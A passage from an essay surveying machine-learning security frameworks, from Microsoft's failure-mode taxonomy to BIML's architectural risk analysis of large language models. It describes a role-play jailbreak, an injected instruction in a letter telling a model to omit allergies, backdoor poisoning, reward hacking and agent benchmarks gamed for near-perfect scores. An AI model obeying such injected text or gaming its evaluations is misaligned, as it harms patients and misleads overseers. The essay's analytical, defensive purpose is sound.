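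The list has 11 intentional failures. For each, Kumar and colleagues recorded which security property it violates, how much the attacker has to know, and whether the attacker breaks the system's access rules. In seven, the attacker breaks no access rule. For example, researchers copied a credit-risk model on the BigML service in ten minutes by sending 1,150 queries, as any customer could. Passwords and permissions do little against such attacks, and Kumar and colleagues wanted lawmakers to consider whether existing laws cover them.

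Whether an attack breaks access rules can depend on the system, however. Kumar and colleagues put poisoning among the seven, which fits Tay, since anyone on Twitter could talk to it. At the hospital, an outsider would need a stolen password to enter false corrections. Both attacks count as poisoning in their list, but an ordinary access control could stop the one at the hospital.

The six unintentional failures are:

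- reward hacking: a system that learns from rewards finds a way to earn them without doing what its designers wanted
- side effects: such a system damages its surroundings while pursuing its goal
- distributional shifts: a system fails when its environment changes
- natural adversarial examples: an unaltered input fools the system
- common corruption: blur, noise, tilting or similar changes cause errors
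- incomplete testing: the developers did not test under realistic conditions

These entries are less detailed than the ones on attacks. Each has a description and an example, and the only consequence listed is to the system's safety. Kumar and colleagues did not ask whether an attacker could exploit an accidental failure, although BIML's case for a joint list depends largely on that possibility. The hospital's problem with chest drains would probably count as incomplete testing. No entry covers the ignored alarms, because the list includes how the system behaves but not how people respond to its output.

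Kumar and colleagues prescribed no technical defences, which they considered specific to each scenario. They instead directed engineers to Microsoft's threat-modelling guidance for machine learning, for use before putting a system into operation, and to a companion "bug bar". The bug bar rates machine learning vulnerabilities alongside ordinary ones as critical, important and so on, so that incident responders can handle both in the same way. Kumar and colleagues wrote that all Microsoft engineers building machine learning systems now had the threat-modelling guidance, but did not report what the engineers had found with it.

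### How 28 organisations secured their systems

In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, another Microsoft team, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), investigated what engineers elsewhere were doing. They interviewed people at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person.

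Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 out of 28, which Microsoft has since repeated. One security analyst worried most about phishing and malware, and thought attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

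The sample was small, excluded startups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. It also contained many cybersecurity firms, hospitals, banks and government bodies, which probably think about security more than most organisations do, so the sample may understate the problem. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports that a later study of 72 participants by Boenisch and others also found low awareness, because practitioners prioritised making their systems work.

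The interviewers asked each organisation which of Microsoft's 11 attacks would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft and only two chose ordinary adversarial examples, which BIML had ranked first. The interviewers suspected that Tay had made poisoning well known. The answers add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.

The organisations may have disagreed with BIML's ranking partly because they were judging harm, while BIML's ranking did not separate harm from likelihood. Microsoft's later guide to assessing AI security risks separates them in a sample table, meant as a starting point for organisations. The table rates poisoning high for impact but low for likelihood, and evasion (the use of adversarial examples) medium for impact but high for likelihood. A low likelihood for poisoning is reasonable for a company that trains only on its own records, but harder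 to defend for a language model trained on public web pages, given how few documents Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor.

No organisation chose an attack on software dependencies or on the supply chain, although 26 of the 28 built their systems with existing frameworks or bought machine learning as a service. Each could name only one attack, so some may still have worried about these. But the Microsoft survey found that many security analysts expected popular frameworks to be secure against attacks on machine learning, perhaps because large companies had released them. Xiao and colleagues had already shown that software built on these frameworks was vulnerable even to ordinary attacks.

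### Assets, life-cycle stages and attackers' tactics

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues proposed a shared collection of attacks, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK, a widely used database from the American research organisation MITRE. ATT&CK breaks attacks down into tactics and procedures. Each entry describes a technique, the groups known to use it and ways to detect it. The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, published in October 2020, applied the same approach to machine learning. It later became MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems).

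This approach divides an attack into steps. At the hospital, an attacker might call the help desk to get a clinician's password, use it to query the classifier, train a copy on the answers, and then alter X-rays until they fool the copy. BIML's grid has separate cells for copying the model and altering its input. An analysis by tactics puts both in sequence with the phone call, so a security team can look for the attacker at several points. It is less useful for the chest drains or the false alarms, which involve no attacker.

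In December 2020, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) published a threat landscape for artificial intelligence, organised by assets and by stages of a system's life cycle. An asset is anything worth protecting, such as the hospital's X-rays, the trained classifier or the server it runs on. Starting from assets suits an organisation that already keeps an inventory of its equipment and data. The life-cycle stages matter because the same asset can face different threats at different times. For instance, mislabelling threatens an X-ray while the hospital is preparing its data, and membership inference threatens it once outsiders can query the classifier. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) cites both the ENISA report and ATLAS.

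An inventory of assets can miss problems in how people use them. The corrections at the hospital were one-sided because the clinicians rechecked only the suspicious X-rays, and a list of files and servers would not show that habit.

### Putting numbers on controls

BIML gave no method for deciding which risks to address first. Breier, Baldwin and colleagues offered a calculation for this in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (December 2020). They defined 31 "evaluation factors", most of which are controls. Seven factors concern data, seven models, seven the computing environment and ten the organisation's general security. For change control, for example, an organisation is at the lowest level if each new model replaces the old one, at the middle level if it keeps old models but has no formal process for returning to them, and at the highest level if it has one.

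The assessor rates each factor's contribution to confidentiality, integrity and availability from 0 to 5, separately for preventing incidents and for responding to them. These base weights are meant to stay the same from one assessment to the next. The assessor then lists the organisation's assets, gives each a value from 1 to 100, and rates how much each factor matters to each asset, again from 0 to 5. For one asset and one security property, factor i gets the relative weight

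Wᵢ = (bᵢ × mᵢ) / (b₁ × m₁ + b₂ × m₂ + … + bₙ × mₙ)

where b is the base weight and m is the factor's rating for that asset. The asset's protection score is

P = W₁ × S₁ + W₂ × S₂ + … + Wₙ × Sₙ

where S, from 0 to 1, measures how well the organisation has implemented each factor.

Breier and colleagues worked through an example with three factors, which could be load balancing, secure data storage and robust training of the model. For preventing damage to the integrity of the first asset, load balancing contributes nothing. Storage has a base weight of 3 and a rating of 2, which makes 6, and robust training has 4 and 5, which makes 20. Their relative weights are therefore 6/26, or 0.23, and 20/26, or 0.77. If the organisation has fully implemented storage but only half implemented robust training, the protection score is

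0.23 × 1 + 0.77 × 0.5 ≈ 0.62

The asset has a value of 45 out of a total of 165, so it adds about 0.27 × 0.62, or 0.17, to the organisation's overall coverage, which can reach at most 1.

The relative weights always add up to 1, so the score measures how well an organisation has implemented the controls on its list, not how much those controls protect it. If the organisation removed robust training from the list, storage would get the full weight and the score would rise from 0.62 to 1, although the asset would be no safer. Breier and colleagues allow assessors to remove only factors that do not apply, and require documented reasons. But the problem can arise without any removal. In their example, only storage protects the integrity of the most valuable asset, with a rating of 1 out of 5, yet fully implementing storage gives that asset a perfect score.

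The framework also estimates what each control costs. Breier and colleagues assumed that costs rise quickly at first, level off, and then rise quickly again near perfection:

cost = maximum cost × ((2S − 1)³ + 1) / 2

In their example, the most cost-efficient implementation scores were 0.8 for load balancing and 0.7 for the other two. This result owes a lot to the assumed curve. Dividing the cost of a single control by S gives

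maximum cost × (4S² − 6S + 3)

which is lowest at S = 0.75, whatever the control is and however much it costs. Breier and colleagues gave no data to support the curve, so an organisation would need its own cost figures before relying on such advice.

They also recommended finding out who might attack and why, but the formulas include neither the motive for an attack nor its likelihood, so the framework is closer to an audit than to the older calculation of probability times impact. An audit can still help a hospital by making someone ask whether anybody has checked the radiologists' labels and whether the engineers can return to last month's classifier.

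### Two attempts to rank threats

Mauri and Damiani (2021), in *STRIDE-AI*, adapted Microsoft's STRIDE checklist to the assets of a machine learning system. Slides on the method, *STRIDE AI*, include training data, parameters, hyperparameters, the model's results and the machines on the network among these assets. The six STRIDE categories correspond to six properties that an asset may need: authenticity, integrity, non-repudiation, confidentiality, availability and authorisation.

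Mauri and Damiani identified the threats using failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. For the hospital's corrections, one failure would be a false label from a stolen account. This would make the classifier less accurate and threaten authenticity and integrity. A possible control is to have a second clinician confirm the corrections. STRIDE-AI is therefore more specific than BIML's list about which property needs protection and which control would protect it.

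They illustrated the method with an industrial case study. A longer version, *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022), applied it to a case from TOREADOR, a European research project. These cases show that an analyst can carry out the procedure on a real system. Testing whether it finds more threats than BIML's list or plain STRIDE would require several teams to analyze the same system using different methods.

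Both older techniques are weak where parts interact. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) criticises STRIDE for ignoring attackers who enter through peripheral devices, and FMEA for concentrating on single components and overlooking how problems spread. FMEA can miss a problem like the hospital's one-sided corrections because no single part has failed.

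Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, paid more attention to connections between parts. They based their model of a typical company system on two real platforms, Uber's Michelangelo and Google's TensorFlow Extended. They noted that in research, one person often runs each step by hand on one computer with a fixed dataset, whereas a production system runs on many computers, takes in new data, retrains automatically and needs monitoring.

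Bitton and colleagues' model has 15 assets, including several that BIML does not list separately among its nine components. Two of these are the repository that stores versions of the machine learning model and the software that monitors for declining performance after release. This partly fills the gap that Chen and Babar's survey suggests at the end of BIML's life cycle. Bitton and colleagues matched the assets to eight threats and 21 attack techniques, and described the access and knowledge each technique requires.

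They rated the severity of attacks using the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare attributes two at a time. For example, if experts judged an attack's impact to be three times as important as its difficulty, those two attributes would get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. These comparisons make the experts' priorities explicit, which BIML's top ten did not. However, the weights are still based on opinions about attacks, not on how often attacks happen.

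They also extended MulVAL, a tool that draws attack graphs, which show how each thing an attacker gains makes the next step possible. The original tool covers software, network connections and file permissions, but treats training data like any other file. At the hospital, its graph might end with an intruder being able to change the stored corrections. The extended tool could continue the path from those corrections to the retrained classifier and its wrong answers. An engineer could then look for the easiest place to block the path.

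This comes closer than BIML's report to the analysis of data flows that Shostack had wanted. But the graphs and all eight threats begin with an attacker. One threat is an adversary who causes so many wrong predictions that a system becomes useless, and Bitton and colleagues gave the example of an intrusion detector with too many false alarms. Their model does not cover a detector that has the same problem because it was badly designed.

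| Work | Starting point | Procedure | What it lists | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIML | Components of a generic system | Examine each component, then the whole | 78 risks by BIML's own count, with and without attackers | Likelihoods, data flows, ordinary software |
| Xiao and colleagues | Layers of code | Fuzz the software and exploit the bugs | 15 numbered bugs, three attack surfaces | Design flaws |
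| Kumar and colleagues | Failures | Collect failures from research, revise with users | 11 attacks, six unintentional failures | Components, users' responses, defences |
| ENISA | Assets and life-cycle stages | Connect threats with the assets at each stage | Assets and threats | The design of a specific system |
| Threat Matrix, later ATLAS | Attackers' tactics | Arrange techniques by the step they serve | Tactics and techniques | Accidents |
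| Breier and colleagues | Controls and assets | Score each control and weight it by asset | 31 evaluation factors | Likelihood of attack |
| Mauri and Damiani | Assets | Apply FMEA and STRIDE to each asset | Failures, threats and controls | Problems that arise between assets |
| Bitton and colleagues | Assets of a production system | Match assets to threats, score attacks, draw attack graphs | 15 assets, eight threats, 21 techniques | Failures without an attacker |

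### Was BIML the first?

Several analyses of whole machine learning systems came before BIML's report, so a claim made around its release, that nobody had done an architectural analysis of machine learning before, is wrong if it means that nobody had analysed whole systems. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues described how data, models and users become entangled, although their subject was maintenance. Papernot and colleagues followed the path of data through a system in 2016, and Xiao and colleagues examined the software beneath the model in 2017. By November 2019, Microsoft had threat-modelling guidance for its own engineers and a public list of failures that included accidents.

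None of these earlier works went through the parts of a generic machine learning system and listed the design weaknesses in each, whether or not anyone had attacked them. Microsoft's engineers may have done something similar for particular products, but companies have little reason to publish the weaknesses of their own systems. BIML's list is therefore an early public analysis of this kind, and perhaps the first, though it was not the first architectural thinking about the subject. It was also incomplete by the standard of McGraw's 2006 chapter, since BIML described no ambiguity analysis.

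Other groups later made similar claims. Breier and colleagues wrote in December 2020 that a comprehensive approach to managing these risks was missing, and they did not cite BIML's report, which had appeared 11 months earlier. In September 2022, Mauri and Damiani still found no well-established approach to threats across the whole life cycle. These statements suggest that BIML's report had not become a common starting point. They are consistent with BIML's claim, since a list of risks is not a complete management process and a new method takes time to become established.

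### What architects still lacked

Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, tried to connect design decisions with their effects on people. They argued that traditional lists of software risks mostly concern the organisation that builds the software. In one list of 64 risks, only two dealt with harm to users. Assessments of an algorithm's social impact described such harm but did not trace it to particular design decisions.

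Their taxonomy therefore has two levels. First-order risks come from choices in a system's purpose, design, data and implementation. Second-order risks are the effects of the resulting failures on the world. Training the hospital's classifier on patients with chest drains creates a first-order risk, which leads to the second-order risk of a missed collapsed lung. Separating the two would have answered part of Shostack's complaint that BIML mixed causes with effects. It also lets a team drop a second-order risk if its system lacks the first-order risk that leads to it.

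Tan and colleagues also considered a system's intended use more closely than a generic diagram can, asking how many people the system affects, whether they can opt out, and how a wrong answer could harm them. For example, a program that scores essays carries little risk when it gives feedback on homework and much more when it marks a national exam. These questions suit the lender's biased model discussed earlier better than a security review does, since the people at risk are the applicants. However, the taxonomy concentrates on the machine learning parts and leaves traditional software risks to older work. Tan and colleagues also left the assessment of the risks for later, so an architect using the taxonomy would still have to decide which risks mattered most.

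In 2024, there was still little published guidance on the architecture of software with AI components. For *Designing Secure AI-based Systems* (2024), Schneider, Saha and colleagues searched four scientific databases for such guidelines. They started with 1,161 articles, and two researchers independently judged each one. Only three met their criteria, and all three were reviews of other people's work. The team also checked 42 documents from organisations that engineers often consult, including ten from MITRE, seven from ENISA and two from NIST. None contained the guidance they were looking for.

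They extracted 16 guidelines from the three articles. One is to include a switch that turns the system's decisions into suggestions for a person to review. Others are to keep an inventory of components and training data, run several models in parallel, and control who can use the output. The last resembles Sculley and colleagues' warning about consumers that a model's owners do not know about. The guidelines would give the hospital's engineers a few concrete features to add, which BIML's list of risks seldom does.

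The evidence behind the guidelines was thin, however. Only one of the 16, on giving the AI component enough computing resources when it is deployed, appeared in more than one of the three articles. Many of the others came from work on ethics or technical debt rather than research on attacks. Schneider and colleagues divided a typical system into eight components and found at least one guideline for six of them, but a single guideline may cover only a small part of what can go wrong in a component.

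The search also had gaps. It used phrases such as "AI system" and "AI component" but not "machine learning", and it excluded anything not published at a conference or in a journal or book. The 20 organisations did not include Microsoft or BIML. An architect who searched the same way would probably have missed BIML's report, whose ten principles include advice on separating the parts of a system and limiting their access to data.

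## How the method was carried over to large language models

BIML next applied its 2020 list to large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. McGraw and colleagues had written that a risk in the generic system will almost certainly turn up in a specific one. If so, the list should fit LLMs. The group could hardly have written it around ChatGPT, the best-known LLM product, which appeared almost three years later.

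McGraw, Figueroa and Bonett published *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* on 24 January 2024 with Katie McMahon, a former vice-president of the music-recognition company Shazam. It lists 81 risks. BIML meant it both to account for the risks of LLMs in detail and to show how engineers could adapt the earlier list of 78 risks to a narrower use.

### Four components inside the vendor's box

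Most companies that use an LLM build an application around a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that a company such as OpenAI or Google has already trained. Suppose a hospital wants software that drafts discharge letters. Its engineers write instructions, send them to the vendor's model with the patient's notes, and decide what happens to the draft, but they have no control over the model's training data.

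BIML's 2020 diagram did not record who controlled each component. This hardly mattered for Google Translate, because one company built and ran everything. In *Q&A*, an interview on the security news site Decipher, McGraw said that when the group adjusted the diagram for LLMs, four of the nine components were in a black box controlled by the vendor. He did not name the four, but the decisions he mentioned (which training set to use, how to divide it, and how to tell when training is done) belong to dataset assembly, the datasets and evaluation. The fourth component is presumably the learning algorithm.

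As McGraw explained to Rik Farrow in their 2024 interview, an LLM goes through three stages of learning in the vendor's hands:

1. The model learns to predict the next piece of text from a huge collection. Nobody has to label anything, which is why the collection can be so large.
2. People show the model what they would like it to answer, and training adjusts the existing parameters towards those answers.
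3. The vendor writes instructions that accompany whatever the user types. McGraw counted this as a kind of learning too, although it makes no deep changes to the network.

The hospital's own instructions therefore come on top of others that its engineers may never have read.

Outsiders have trouble finding out how big these models are. McGraw told Farrow that OpenAI had stopped publishing such figures with GPT-4, and that BIML had arrived at its own (1.4 trillion parameters and $63 million for training) by "fishing around a lot". In the same conversation he gave 1.4 trillion as the number of data points the model had learned from. He told Decipher that current models had 1.7 trillion connections and 14 trillion training examples. None of these numbers is safe to rely on, and their inconsistency tends to support his complaint about secrecy.

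BIML attributed 23 of the 81 risks, or 28%, to the black box. It sorted the rest by component or listed them as risks of the whole system. For the 23, the vendor has already decided how much risk to accept, and the customer inherits that decision with the model. McGraw likewise said in TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models* that users have little ability to manage flaws inside a foundation model.

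The hospital's engineers can still check the model's output, but this is harder than with the X-ray classifier because an LLM returns free text and, as McGraw pointed out, may give different answers to the same prompt. A range check that catches a temperature of 98.6 has no obvious equivalent for a paragraph about medication.

### What became of the 2020 risks

McGraw and Farrow discussed much of the new top ten. The table pairs seven of those risks with the risks in the 2020 list that have the most similar descriptions.

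| Risk in the 2024 top ten | Closest 2020 entry | Place in the 2020 top ten | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive pollution | raw:8:looping | None | The loop now runs through the public web and across companies |
| Data debt | raw:2:trustworthiness | Sixth | The data are too large for anyone to check |
| Improper use | model:1:improper re-use | Part of fourth | It now includes people who only type requests |
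| Prompt manipulation | input:1:adversarial examples; system:9:API encoding | First; none | Ordinary sentences do the work of altered pixels |
| Poison in the data | data:1:poisoning | Second | "Poison" also covers foul material that nobody planted |
| Data ownership | raw:4:legal | None | Authors and companies are suing over training data |
| Encoding integrity | assembly:1:encoding integrity | Ninth | The model builds most of its own representation |

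All seven recognisably descend from entries in the 2020 list, which gives limited support to the 2020 premise. An entry as broad as "trustworthiness" will match almost any problem with data, and the same people wrote and adapted the list. A stricter test would have asked engineers outside BIML to analyse an LLM application using the 2020 list, then compared their findings with those of a team that had no list.

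The totals don't show how much the list changed. A rise from 78 to 81 could mean three additions, or 30 additions and 27 removals, and the 2020 list actually has 79 entries, not 78.

The risks carried over much better than their ranking did. Adversarial examples ranked first in 2020, but recursive pollution ranked first for LLMs, and the earlier risk it developed from was not in the 2020 top ten. A generic list may therefore help engineers identify risks but not decide which to fix first, and an engineer who had relied on the 2020 ranking would have started with the wrong risk for an LLM. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) similarly notes that not every catalogued risk is relevant to every use of a foundation model, so someone has to choose among them. It reports that researchers have done plenty of work on lists of risks (some with ten entries, others with thousands) and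 on tests for particular risks, but relatively little on choosing which risks to test for.

The obstacles to reproducing a result also changed. In 2020 they were careless reporting and GPU arithmetic. By 2024 the main obstacle was cost, since a researcher who wants to know whether cleaner data make a better LLM has to train two LLMs. McGraw thought vendors had little reason to spend tens of millions of dollars on such a comparison once they had a model that worked.

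### Recursive pollution and data debt

BIML calls it recursive pollution when an LLM's mistakes get onto the web and into the training data of later models. McGraw compared it to a guitarist standing too close to the amplifier. He also gave Decipher a more mathematical explanation, in which each round of training cuts off the tails of a bell curve.

That version is easy to work through. Suppose some feature of human writing, such as sentence length, follows a bell curve, and a model reproduces only the values within two standard deviations of the average. The next model fits a new bell curve to that output and cuts it in the same way. Each generation keeps about 88% of the previous spread, so after five generations

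0.88⁵ ≈ 0.53

and the writing varies only about half as much as the original. McGraw's concern was that the tails hold the interesting material, such as the questions that medical experts still argue about.

However, the loss of the tails explains blandness better than it explains error, because it removes rare mistakes along with rare truths. Errors grow only if they are already common, like a wrong date that several chatbots give and websites then copy. McGraw treated the two effects as one, although they need different remedies. Keeping the original human text in the training data preserves rare phrases but does not correct a popular mistake. To correct it, he said, someone would have to train models on data without the errors, and someone else would have to decide what counted as an error, which he expected to cause arguments.

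BIML's other top risk is data debt. *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), a BIML press release, describes this debt as accumulating when vast training sets turn out to be full of "poison, garbage, nonsense, and noise" that is hard or impossible to remove. As with technical debt, the vendor postpones work, in this case checking the text it has taken.

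A review of the training data that is put off until later may never happen. A thousand people each reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than ten years to read a training set of 1.4 trillion words. Software can filter text much faster, but the filters in the simulation by Graf and colleagues let planted comments through about as often as ordinary ones.

Farrow suggested training a model on a smaller, cleaner collection, such as Virginia law alone. McGraw replied that every case ever written down in the state would come to a "data puddle", far too little for an LLM, though he admitted that nobody knew how small a collection could be and still give useful results. He also worried that companies were fencing off large collections they had once shared, which he called data feudalism. Farrow pointed out, and McGraw agreed, that an old fenced-off collection has the advantage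 of containing no output from newer models.

### Prompt manipulation

A prompt is the text that a user or an application gives to an LLM. Prompt manipulation means wording the prompt so that the model does something its makers tried to prevent. McGraw's example was a chatbot that refused to talk like a pirate. The user asked whether it knew of Bard, Google's rival chatbot, and it said yes. When the user then asked it to pretend to be Bard, it agreed and talked like a pirate.

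An attacker can also hide instructions in material that the model reads for someone else. If the hospital's software summarises letters from outside doctors, a letter could contain a line instructing the model to leave out the patient's allergies. The model receives the doctor's text and the hospital's instructions as one stream of words, so it can't reliably tell which words are commands. BIML had described this confusion in 2020 under [system:9:API encoding]. It is probably the best single piece of evidence for the premise that generic risks carry over, because BIML had already listed the risk before a new kind of product made it urgent.

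### From advice to designers to rules for vendors

Weakness analysis, the step in McGraw's 2006 procedure that deals with outside software, is difficult with a foundation model because only the vendor can check the assumptions that the engineers write down. The hospital might assume, for example, that the vendor never trained the model on its patients' notes, or that the vendor tested it on medical text.

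The method was meant for designers, but BIML later used it to argue for regulation. In 2020 McGraw and colleagues had only asked groups that publish models to describe what the models do. In 2024 BIML wrote that users had no useful metrics for choosing between foundation models, and that opening the black box would make the choice possible. Its report offers regulators a suggestion for each of the 23 black-box risks. McGraw compared the disclosure he wanted to the label on a can of food, which would tell a customer that the ingredients included Reddit or 4chan. In Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’*, he demanded that vendors list exactly what they had collected from the internet.

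McGraw conceded to Farrow that knowing the sources would give people some idea of what a model had become but would not explain how it works. A label listing them would also be too coarse to reveal some attacks. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and a vendor that truthfully listed "public web pages" would not disclose such documents, most likely because it would not know about them. An attacker might even use the list to choose which sites to poison.

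*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports a broader objection from Guha and others, who argue that disclosure rules may be feasible and cheap to adopt yet give consumers no protection they can act on. For example, if the hospital learned that its vendor had trained on Reddit, it could not retrain the model, and the other vendors might well have done the same. Disclosure is more useful when it could change a decision. The hospital would want to know whether the training data included the medical exam the vendor cites in its advertising, because the model's score on that exam would then mean little.

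Vendors have volunteered little of this information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual comparison of developers, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The scores aren't strictly comparable, since the 2025 edition added new indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But training data was among the topics companies were most opaque about, and the researchers also found problems with how developers reported overlap between training and test data. If disclosure is useful, these gaps are a reason to require it.

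BIML's order of priorities is harder to defend. It wanted regulators to deal with foundation models first and their uses second, and called it "folly" to control use without controlling design. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) partly supports this by quoting Apostol Vassilev, a NIST researcher, who says the guardrails that companies put around LLMs are easy to get past. Yet the severity of a risk often depends on the use, as it did with the X-ray classifier's false alarms. The same model might suggest film titles and draft the hospital's letters, and a rule about what goes into the model would not distinguish between these uses. Attackers may also not bother with the model. Daryan Dehghanpisheh of Protect AI, a security company, told Dark Reading that it would be much easier to find a company's machine learning engineers on LinkedIn and deceive them.

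BIML presented no experiments and did not show that its proposed rules would work. Educated Guesswork (2026), in a working draft on AI security policy, describes the general difficulty that the technology moves too fast for policymakers to easily tell effective measures from useless or harmful ones.

### How newer frameworks are arranged

NIST still arranges its taxonomy by attack. The January 2024 edition has one branch for predictive models and another for generative models. According to Dark Reading, the generative branch adds abuse, which includes prompt injection, to the usual concerns of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The March 2025 edition keeps both branches. MITRE ATLAS also still starts from the attacker.

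McGraw was scornful of this approach. He told Farrow that NIST had collected the known attacks and believed it could declare a new system secure if they failed against it. Vassilev's remarks don't fit that description, because he said that practically all existing defences were limited and incomplete and that he expected a long cat-and-mouse game. McGraw was equally scornful of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to see whether it is safe. He was right that a failed attack proves little, but his own 2006 procedure begins with known attacks before moving on to other methods, and a catalogue like NIST's is useful for that first step. The catalogue needs constant updating. NIST counted more than 5,000 papers on adversarial machine learning in the two years before the 2024 edition, compared with fewer than 3,500 from 2011 to 2020.

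Google's *SAIF (Secure AI Framework) Risk Map* looks more like BIML's work. It links each of 15 risks to the components where someone could introduce it and to those where someone could notice it. Shostack had complained that BIML mixed causes with effects, and this arrangement separates them. For instance, the damage from a poisoned dataset may first become visible in the model's answers, so the engineers who could prevent it may not be the ones who see it.

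The map's contents are closer to an attack taxonomy. At least eight of the 15 risks are named after attacks, including data poisoning, prompt injection and model exfiltration (stealing the model). A few can occur without an attacker, such as training on data that the developer had no right to use. None of the 15 names refers to overfitting, irreproducible results or ignored alarms. The map's resemblance to BIML's diagram is also not evidence of borrowing, because Papernot and colleagues had already followed data through a system in 2016.

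*Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui et al., 2024) also organises risks by component. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's summary, it divides an LLM system into four modules (input, language model, toolchain and output) and sorts 12 risks and 44 subtopics among them. Under input, it distinguishes unsafe requests made by harmless users from those designed as attacks, so it includes problems that arise without an adversary. But it treats the whole foundation model as one module. This matches what the hospital's engineers can see, but it hides the distinction between data, training and testing that BIML had tried to make visible.

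The choice between components and attacks is less of a divide than it was in 2020, because a framework can use one for its layout and the other for its contents. This gives engineers more options, but not necessarily clearer advice. Fortune (2026) described the field in April 2026 as fragmented, with overlapping frameworks, competing recommendations and little agreement on where to start. Even what it meant to measure an AI system's security was unsettled.

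BIML took up that last question a few weeks later in *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), which argues that no benchmark can measure security, a property of a whole system, and that a model that does well on security tasks is not necessarily secure. BIML cited research from the University of California, Berkeley, showing that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents (programs that use a model to take actions) could be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing any tasks. It compared AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998, when the industry was preoccupied with buffer overflows and penetration testing. In 2019 McGraw had compared it with software security in the early 1990s, and the two comparisons suggest that AI security had since developed at about the same pace as software security did in the 1990s.

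Instead of a direct measure of security, BIML recommended cleaner training data and good assurance processes. It also pointed to the Building Security In Maturity Model, which compares companies by what they do to secure their software. Like the scores of Breier and colleagues, this model measures security practices rather than how well they protect a system.

A test environment is a system, and its boundaries have to be designed. When developers attributed incidents in 2026 to misconfigured test environments, they described the immediate mistake, which may have been a single wrong setting. But if only one setting separates a model under test from outside computers, the design depends on nobody ever getting that setting wrong. This is a flaw in McGraw's sense, and correcting the setting would not remove it.
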